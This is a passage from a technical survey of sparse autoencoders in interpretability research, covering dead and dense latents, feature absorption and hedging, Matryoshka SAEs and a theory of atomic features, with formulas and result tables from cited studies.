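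A commenter on the post proposed that these latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so they change more slowly as it fires less. If a latent does nothing useful, the sparsity penalty pushes its encoder towards whatever direction makes it fire least. Many useless latents could therefore end up with the same encoder direction, while nothing would bring their decoder directions together. If that direction were blocked, they would move to whichever remaining direction made them fire least. The few tokens they fire on also wouldn't need to have a subject in common.

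The commenter had some evidence for this. In useful latents, the dot product of encoder and decoder weights was close to 1, while in the ultra-rare ones it was spread around zero, as you would expect if they weren't reconstructing anything. Nanda found the argument persuasive. But if it were right, the latents should keep getting rarer, and Nanda had seen their frequencies begin to rise after about 1.6 billion tokens. Nanda had also been resetting the rarest latents every 120 million tokens, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

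Anthropic's February 2024 note *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* restates an earlier finding that most latents in very wide SAEs ended up in the ultra-rare cluster.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

Using identical settings, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*). Latents dying gradually during training doesn't explain this difference. In the worst cases, most latents were already dead before the first training step.

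Their explanation begins by splitting the activation into its mean μ and the rest. The biases are zero at the start, so a latent's pre-activation is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is a constant shift and the second is a signal that varies from token to token. Suppose one dimension of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension has a shift of −10. Its signal has a standard deviation of only about 1, so the latent will almost never fire. With a weight of +0.01, it would fire on every token.

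Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. (This γ has nothing to do with the shrinkage ratio in the section on sparsity.) They first normalise each token's activation, because a few very long activations would otherwise inflate σ and hide the offset.

The share of latents that start out dead follows from γ in a few steps:

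1. Each latent's encoder weights start as a random direction of length 1. Across latents, the shifts therefore follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√n, where n is the activation's dimension.
2. A latent's signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√n. Among 100,000 tokens, the largest signal is about C = 4.26 standard deviations.
3. A latent never gets above zero if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√n.

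Dividing this limit by the standard deviation of the shifts removes n and gives

dead share with ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to get into the top k on at least one token. When γ is large, the shifts determine the ranking almost completely, so a latent has to reach the shift that only k of the M latents exceed. This lies t standard deviations above zero, and

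dead share with TopK ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

With k = 64, M = 8,192 and γ = 5, t is 2.42 and C/γ is 0.85. The ReLU formula gives Φ(−0.85), or about 20 percent, and the TopK formula gives Φ(1.57), or about 94 percent, which includes the 20 percent that can't get above zero. As γ grows, the ReLU share approaches one half, because a random direction is equally likely to point towards the mean or away from it. The TopK share approaches 99.2 percent, so the same 64 latents are active on every token.

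The team tested the formulas on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK (1 would mean identical rankings). The ReLU formula predicted too many deaths in some protein-model layers because signals there take extreme values more often than they would under a bell curve. In one such layer, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, enough to activate latents counted as dead under the formula.

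Language models generally have fewer dead latents because their activations have smaller offsets. GPT-2's γ is below 1, while γ is about 8 in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3 and about 15 in AlphaFold 3. In the protein models, a few dimensions have large, nearly constant values on every token. It's unclear why, but the type of data can't be the whole explanation, since the share of dead latents within ESM3 ranges from over 80 percent in early layers to under 20 percent in later ones. A language model can also have many dead latents. At one layer of ModernBERT, 55 percent were dead at the start. Only 87 of the 454 layers come from language models, and none come from Gemma, Llama or Qwen.

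### Why training revives some of them slowly

In principle, the shared bias can learn the mean and remove the offset. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known values of γ to see how fast this happens. Most latents that had positive pre-activations but never made the top k revived within 200,000 steps. Meanwhile, the live latents learned to reconstruct the mean and then weakened, which left room in the top k for others.

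Latents with permanently negative pre-activations could revive only as the bias moved toward the mean, and they never revived when the team froze the bias. After 2 million steps, the bias had covered about 90 percent of the distance to the mean at γ = 20, but only 50 to 70 percent at γ = 30 or more, where 75 to 90 percent of all latents were still dead.

The bias learns the mean slowly, partly because a change in the bias has the same effect whatever the input, while a small change in an encoder weight has a large effect when the input is large. The live latents therefore capture the mean first, which leaves little error to train the bias and slows it further. With the latents frozen, the bias got within 1 percent of the mean in about 120,000 steps.

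Weakening the live latents also pushes some of them below zero, and they die. At γ = 20, these deaths cancelled about half of the revivals, and at γ = 30 roughly all of them, so a steady count of dead latents can hide a lot of turnover.

### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies were designed before anyone had separated these causes. The table shows which dead latents each can help.

| Remedy | What it does | Which dead latents it helps |
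|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Gives dead latents new weights during training | Any, but they can die again |
| Ghost gradients | Give dead latents an artificial gradient | Some that die during training |
| AuxK loss | Trains dead latents on the remaining error | Those with positive pre-activations outside the top k |
| Tied initialisation | Starts each encoder direction parallel to the decoder direction | Many in large dictionaries, for reasons nobody has isolated |
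| Warm-up | Starts with a low learning rate or sparsity penalty | Those that large early updates or strong penalties would kill |
| Centring | Starts the shared bias at the centre of the activations | Those dead from the start because of an offset |
| Whitening | Gives all main directions of variation equal variance | Those dead from the start because a few directions dominate |
| Adaptive elastic net | Changes the sparsity penalty | Many that plain TopK leaves dead, though not at every setting |

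Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which points dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Nanda's simpler version drew new random weights and still ended with 60 percent of latents in the ultra-rare cluster. Ghost gradients followed in early 2024, and at least one implementation had a bug. The size of a ghost gradient depends on the exponential of the latent's pre-activation, so the gradient almost vanishes when the pre-activation is far below zero. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients didn't fix deaths caused by an offset.

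Gao and colleagues developed the AuxK loss. Let e = x − x̂ be the error that the live latents leave. The method reconstructs e from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and adds the squared error of this second reconstruction to the training loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the second reconstruction and α is typically 1/32. The extra term adds about 10 percent to training compute. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died in an SAE with 2 million latents for GPT-2 small. The AuxK loss and tied initialisation together prevented most of these deaths, and only 7 percent of the 16 million latents in the group's largest GPT-4 SAE were dead. The encoder and decoder are tied only at initialisation and can diverge during training.

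The AuxK loss also passes pre-activations through a ReLU, so it can't train a latent that is always below zero. According to Simon and colleagues, it mainly keeps latents from dropping below zero when the live ones weaken. It doesn't make the bias learn faster. The loss works well at γ values of about 10 to 20. At 30 or more, most latents below zero started there, and the loss helps much less.

Centring is the most direct fix for an offset. At the start of training, it reduced the share of dead latents from 83 percent to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98 to under 5 percent on AlphaFold 3. On the middle layer of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25 percent with the AuxK loss and almost none with centring. The revived latents were also useful. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an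 uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents.

The share of dead latents can depend on which centre is subtracted from the activations. A few tokens with extreme activations can pull the average far from where most activations are. At the ModernBERT layer with 55 percent dead latents, subtracting the average raised the share to 89 percent. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, reduced it to zero.

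Centring didn't solve the problem for Evo 1, a genome model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99 percent of the variance. Only latents aligned with those few directions could get into the top k. With centring, 73 percent of latents were still dead at the start, but whitening revived them all.

Centring changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia because there was little offset to remove. Latents in small language models can still die for other reasons. Gao and colleagues already initialised the bias at the geometric median, so an offset is unlikely to explain why up to 90 percent of latents died in their SAE for GPT-2 small. That SAE had about 250 times as many latents as the SAEs Simon and colleagues trained.

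Strong sparsity penalties and high learning rates can also kill latents that were active at first. The strongest L1 penalty that Simon and colleagues tried left about 80 percent of latents dead in a centred ReLU SAE for an image model. Raising the penalty gradually is a natural precaution, and Gao and colleagues did this over the first 5 percent of training in some of their comparison SAEs for GPT-4, instead of resampling. There is less evidence that learning-rate warm-up helps. Gao and colleagues mostly trained without it, so it isn't essential, but they don't report testing it on its own.

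Adam, the usual optimiser, can also stop latents from firing. It bases its updates on running averages of past gradients, which go out of date while a latent is silent. When the latent next fires, it can get an oversized update that silences it again. SparseAdam, a variant, updates the averages only when there is a gradient, and Simon and colleagues cite work in which this substantially reduced the number of dead latents.

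### Feature starvation and the elastic net

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the same problem "feature starvation" but blame the L1 penalty. When decoder directions overlap heavily, a small change in the activation can cause a large change in the combination of latents that minimises the loss. They argue that an encoder with one matrix and a ReLU can't reproduce these large changes, so training pushes the affected latents below zero.

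They propose an adaptive elastic net, with the loss

L = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁f₁ + … + w_M f_M) + λ₂(f₁² + … + f_M²)

The squared terms limit how fast the ideal strengths can change. With the group's setting of λ₂ = 0.0001, the strengths can change by at most about 35 times as much as the activation. The weights w_i are lower for latents with higher average strength, which reduces shrinkage in those latents.

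The group compared this SAE with a TopK SAE on Pythia 70M, using 4,096 latents, and on Llama 3.1 8B, using 131,072:

| Model | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
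| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The elastic net had fewer dead latents in every case except the sparsest Pythia SAE, but it always explained less variance. On Llama at an L0 of 128, it had about 80,000 live latents and explained 47 percent of the variance, while TopK explained 66 percent with about 26,000.

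Chaudhry and colleagues trained the TopK SAE without an AuxK loss and started its bias at zero. They left out such aids deliberately to compare the basic methods, so the results don't show an advantage over TopK as people normally train it. They also trained the Llama SAEs on only about 400 million tokens and suggest that some specialised latents may not have had enough examples.

They also attribute the more even use of latents on Pythia to heavier penalties on highly active latents, but their formula gives those latents lighter L1 penalties. The squared terms seem a likelier cause. If two latents have the same direction, the squared penalty is 4λ₂ when one fires at strength 2 but only 2λ₂ when both fire at strength 1, so it favors sharing a feature among similar latents. A latent kept alive this way may not add a new concept.

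### Dense latents and the suspicion that they are artefacts

An offset can also make latents fire on nearly every token. At the start of training, this happens to latents that point towards the mean, while those that point away from it never fire. The bias could account for the offset instead, which is one reason to suspect that dense latents are artefacts.

A high L0 may also cause latents to fire on most tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE allowed enough active latents can learn the directions with the most variance and use them on most tokens. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, they saw this begin at around k = 256 and become clear at k = 512. The latents also became noticeably less interpretable.

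Several of the densest latents in GPT-2 small had an obvious meaning. One, active on about 40 percent of tokens, fired more strongly later in the text, and another, active on about 35 percent, fired more strongly earlier. A third had a large, nearly constant value at the first token, and a fourth responded to repetitive text such as lists of dates. Some dense latents had a partner with almost exactly the opposite decoder direction. The less frequently active latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and the researchers guessed that it existed only to cancel spurious activations of the other, which would be a sign of failed optimisation.

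### The retraining experiment

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the SAE's training or from the activations. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the activations, and trained new SAEs on the result. If dense latents were a by-product of training, new ones should have appeared in other directions, but very few did. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAEs had dense latents as before. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

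Something about particular directions in the activations therefore causes the density. The experiment doesn't show that the language model uses those directions, or that each dense latent represents one thing. An SAE might learn frequently firing latents just because the activations vary a lot along those directions.

Sun and colleagues also explain the opposite pairs differently from Gao and colleagues. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. They scored each latent against every other by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder directions, and kept each latent's highest score. Two exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that fire on over 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-identical latents would score just as high, but they found no such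 pairs.

### What some dense latents track

The team then tried to interpret the dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some track position from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. The sentence and paragraph latents are most common before layer 10. One paragraph latent didn't respond to line breaks the team inserted mid-paragraph, so it doesn't just count tokens since the last line break. It makes sense for a model to carry this information on every token, since the length of a sentence so far affects whether a full stop comes next.

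Other dense latents affect how certain the model's predictions are. The unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, maps some directions in the residual stream to almost zero. Movement along these directions can still affect the logits because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before applying the matrix. A larger component along one of them leaves the other components smaller after rescaling, which shrinks all the logits. With only two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88 and 12 percent, and halving the logits gives 73 and 27 percent, a more even distribution with higher entropy.

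At layer 25, about 40 percent of dense latents lie partly in these ignored directions. The combined activation of one opposite pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output. Removing the component along the pair's directions lowered the entropy. This effect was much weaker when the team kept the rescaling factor fixed, as expected if this explanation is right. Other latents in the same directions had hardly any effect on entropy.

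Another group of latents, in the middle layers, fires on long stretches of text about one topic. In one passage, a latent at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether such latents mark the current topic, Sun and colleagues steered the model along each direction and had a language model judge which topic the continuation matched. For the 11 pairs where this worked best, the judge was undecided 2 to 5 percent of the time when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent of the time with examples from other texts. This suggests that the latents' meaning depends on context, though the team can't rule out a general meaning too abstract to describe.

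In the early layers, some dense latents fire mostly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Near the output, others promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Layer 25 has 21 of these letter latents, a fifth of all its dense latents. That implies roughly 105 dense latents, less than 1 percent of the dictionary. But since each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

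Some dense latents follow position or entropy, which helps explain the low scores that Smith and colleagues found for frequently firing latents. A description based on the subject of the text will do badly for such a latent, even if the latent has a precise role. This doesn't explain all the low scores, because Sun and colleagues could classify fewer than half of the dense latents, and some of their criteria were loose. For example, a rank correlation of 0.4 was enough for a latent to count as tracking position. They suspect that some of the unclassified latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

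Even when the model has dense features, an SAE may not separate them correctly. Training for sparsity helps narrow down the possible sets of directions only if the features are often absent. When two features are present on most tokens, two mixtures of them can reconstruct the activations just as well as the features themselves, with little or no loss of sparsity. Sun and colleagues think this may be why the latents for sentence position and paragraph position were hard to tell apart.

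## Splitting, absorption and mixed latents

Sparse features are easier to separate than dense ones, but an SAE can still divide them wrongly among its latents when one feature implies another. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and every instance of "short" begins with S. How the SAE represents such pairs depends on its dictionary size and on how strongly training enforces sparsity.

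### When one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer model and found that a latent in a small dictionary often had several narrower counterparts in a larger one. They called this splitting. For example, a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, had three counterparts, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes readable text.

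Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a similar split in Gemma 2 2B. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". This split is harmless because the two latents together still cover every token that starts with the letter. To detect such splits, they trained classifiers on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the classifier catches). Adding the second latent raised the score by about 0.08 for L and made almost no difference for N.

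Splitting does more damage when the language model uses the general property but no latent represents it any more. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The punctuation direction then remains only as a shared component of the narrower latents' decoder directions. Someone tracing how the model uses punctuation would have to find all of these latents and notice what they have in common. This is manageable for three punctuation marks but much harder for a property such as beginning with S, which thousands of words share.

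### How absorption lowers the loss

A general latent can also survive with holes in it. Suppose a general feature is present on 10 percent of tokens and a specific one on 2 percent, and the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Let their directions be g and s, at right angles and with length 1, and let both features have strength 1 when present. An SAE with two latents can then reconstruct every activation exactly in two ways:

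- The general latent has the decoder direction g and fires on 10 percent of tokens, and the specific latent has the direction s and fires on 2 percent. On average, 0.12 latents fire per token.
- The specific latent has the direction g + s. The general latent stays silent where the specific one fires, so it fires on only 8 percent of tokens. On average, 0.10 latents fire per token.

The distorted solution, called absorption, reconstructs the input equally well, so pressure towards sparsity favours it. The encoder can easily produce it, because with input weights g − s, the general latent outputs 1 on g and 0 on g + s.

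The L1 penalty adds up strengths rather than counting latents, but it has the same preference. If decoder directions must have length 1, the specific latent needs a strength of 1.41 to supply g + s. The strengths then add up to 0.108 per token on average, still less than 0.12. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this without the length rule. Let the specific latent take over a share δ of the general direction, while the general latent's strength on those tokens falls by the same share. The average sum of strengths is

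p_both × (2 − δ) + p_general only

where the two p's are the shares of tokens with both features and with only the general one. The sum falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, so training can reach full absorption by small steps. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees a place among the active latents for something else, which lowers the reconstruction error.

Training on artificial data confirmed this. An L1 SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only together with another (the general one), the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific latent and still learned the other two correctly. A BatchTopK SAE did the same in a slightly larger experiment. Even when 5 percent of the specific feature's occurrences were without the general one, the general latent's strength still fell from 1 to 0.67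 wherever both were present. Absorption was also partial when the general feature's strength varied, with the general latent firing weakly on some inputs and not at all on others.

Strong sparsity pressure can also merge several specific concepts into the general one. Suppose k specific concepts under one general concept are active together, and each has a part of squared length α² that the general direction misses. If each active latent costs λ, coding the specific concepts separately costs λk. A single general latent costs λ + α²k, counting its error, and is cheaper when

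λ > α²k / (k − 1)

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give this boundary in *HiPACE*. They also call the outcome absorption, although here it is the specific concepts that disappear. In all 30 settings they tested on artificial data, the boundary predicted where the switch happens to within 15 percent.

### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues chose a general feature whose true cases they could list, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled activations, on the residual stream at the new word. They then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's in each Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000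 latents.

None of these SAEs matched the probes' average F1 score. At low L0, the first-letter latents usually fired on words that began with the correct letter, but missed many of them. At high L0, they detected more of these words but also fired on words that began with other letters. The best L0 varied by letter and was lowest for rare letters such as Z.

Latent 6510 at layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the S probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

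Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while removing any other latent had little effect. Removing all of latent 1085 except its component along the S probe direction had no significant effect, so the model's answer depended on that component.

They turned this case into a measure, the absorption rate:

1. Find the latent or latents that best detect a letter, allowing for harmless splits.
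2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the average of the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has a clearly larger effect than any other (a lead of at least 1 in the score) and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
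5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The absorption rate rose with dictionary size, fell as L0 increased, and showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in the group's L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs for the Llama model. Bussmann and colleagues, using this kind of test, report a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

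The measure underestimates absorption because it misses words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the original word's activation no longer affects the answer. A bigger uncertainty is how far the rates apply to other concepts, since spelling has an unusually strict hierarchy, with thousands of words under each letter.

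Even so, the results make a silent latent hard to interpret. Suppose 8 percent of words begin with S, and an S latent fires only on those words but misses half of them. When it is silent, the chance that the word begins with S is still about 4 percent. The misses are also systematic, occurring where a more specific latent fires instead. If a latent for deceptive text failed in this way, it could miss a whole type of deception every time. A dashboard wouldn't show this, because it lists only the passages where a latent fires.

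Absorption also makes latents less reliable for editing. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the one for another letter. Some words changed completely and others were unaffected.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary can reduce absorption, since an SAE without a latent for "short" can't absorb anything into it. But its latents tend to pick up parts of features that have no latent of their own, which is the same hedging that too low an L0 causes.

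Suppose a general feature occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with a specific one on another 10 percent, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along the general direction, the SAE misses the specific feature, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the specific direction reduces the error to 0.07. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, plotted the loss for this case and found that it was lowest when the latent mixed the two directions, with or without a sparsity penalty.

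They also trained single-latent SAEs on pairs of features. When the features were independent, the latent learned only one of them, and the decoder's bias captured some of the other. When one feature implied the other, the latent learned a mixture of the two. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixing never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. A strong penalty prevented mixing when the features were only moderately correlated and each could occur alone. With one latent per feature, the SAEs learned correlated features correctly as long as neither implied the other.

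Absorption and hedging differ in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure towards sparsity | Pressure to reduce squared error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, or nearly | Any correlation |
| What goes wrong | The general latent's encoder and the specific latent's decoder | The same latent's encoder and decoder |
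| In a wider dictionary | Usually gets worse | Gets better |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and trained it on another 250 million tokens, alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, training should have removed that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. They looked only at decoders because absorption would change the old latents' encoders instead.

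In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below. It decreased as the dictionary grew but never reached zero, even with 65,536 latents. In one example, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The original latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in these and other kinds of links.

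Choosing the dictionary size therefore involves a tradeoff between mixed latents and absorption. A larger dictionary has room for features that were previously mixed into other latents, but the new, specific latents can then absorb the general ones.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set in which no unit can be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

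They began by moving latents between SAEs, which they call stitching. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, adding the latent to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, because the latent captured something the smaller SAE had missed. Above 0.7, adding the latent usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Such a latent could instead replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE, which almost always made the reconstruction sparser.

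Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One fires on "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent, so some of its error came from missing features, not only from representing known features too coarsely. Two Gemma Scope SAEs gave a similar result but required a lower similarity threshold of 0.4, so there is no universal cutoff for what counts as a new latent.

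Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one at once. The group illustrates why with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can represent every combination, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, each combination can have its own, so only one has to be active. Sparsity therefore favours nine latents even if the language model represents colour and shape separately.

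Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs to see what such latents contain. This "meta-SAE" has 2,304 latents, about four of which are active for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the last component if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature. A latent for the Android operating system had components for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

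The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. When GPT-4o-mini saw only descriptions of the active components, it picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The components also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share simpler parts. But 45 percent of the variance is unexplained, so those parts don't fully describe a typical latent. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them.

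Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and recommend choosing one for the task. On eight classification datasets, the size at which a single latent worked best varied between datasets.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues tried to get general and specific latents from one SAE. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several initial groups to reconstruct the activation alone. In their main experiment, the groups were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and all 65,536. The loss adds up their errors:

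L = ‖x − x̂_2,048‖² + ‖x − x̂_6,144‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_65,536‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. There is also the usual extra term against dead latents.

In the earlier example with features on 10 and 2 percent of tokens, suppose the general latent belongs to the innermost group and the specific one doesn't. If the general latent doesn't fire on the 2 percent, the innermost reconstruction lacks the general direction there, so absorption now adds 0.02 to its average squared error.

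On artificial data with general and specific features, the group's Matryoshka SAE kept the general latents active alongside the specific ones, while an ordinary SAE showed absorption. The group also compared SAEs on a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a Lily latent and a latent for female names with no such exceptions.

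On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE compared with BatchTopK as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier and at degrading the classifier for one class only. Its automated interpretability scores were about the same. Most of its results improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often got worse. It took about 50 percent longer to train. It damaged the model's predictions about as much at higher L0 values but somewhat more at low ones. On models trained to play chess, where the true features are known, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage.

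They also have more hedging, because the innermost groups are in effect very small dictionaries. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder while absorption subtracts it, so the two could cancel out in the right proportion. They gave each group's error its own weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

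On Gemma 2 2B, they used five groups and made each group's error weight a fixed multiple of the next outer group's. A multiple of 0 keeps only the outermost error and gives an ordinary SAE, while a multiple of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. About 0.75 worked best for sparse probing, splitting and the single-class test, and absorption stayed low. Higher multiples worked better for removing a misleading cue. They couldn't explain this difference, because that test and the single-class test should measure the same thing. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every latent, because the right balance depends on the features involved.

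*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit, an encoder that picks a latent, subtracts its contribution and picks the next one to fit what remains. In principle, this lets an SAE represent a general concept first and the specific details afterwards. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses the problem that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

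### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that ordinary SAEs may overcome many of these faults if they are large enough and have enough active latents. They tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. They did not test the residual stream of GPT-2, Gemma or any other model that predicts text, so their results don't directly apply to the SAEs described so far.

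The theory assumes that every vector is an exact sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed dictionary of M. If the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can represent every vector exactly with fewer than K active directions. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K active directions for some vectors.

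A real SAE usually has far fewer latents than there are atoms. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, with the most frequent atoms first, and let

T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M

be the total for the atoms after the first m. A dictionary of size m that is close to optimal and has the right sparsity recovers every atom for which p_i is at least a constant times T(m). As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so more atoms meet the condition and none drops out. The guarantee is weak: if frequencies fall as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of m. SAEs recovered many more in the group's simulations.

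Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts from two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the directions for gemini-embedding-2 and 69 percent for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components.

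They also tested whether general latents return after splitting, using labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Average F1 scores were highest in the two largest dictionaries at every level of each hierarchy. For words beginning with "a", they found the latent in each Gemini SAE that best detected the letter and measured how many words it caught:

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
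|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

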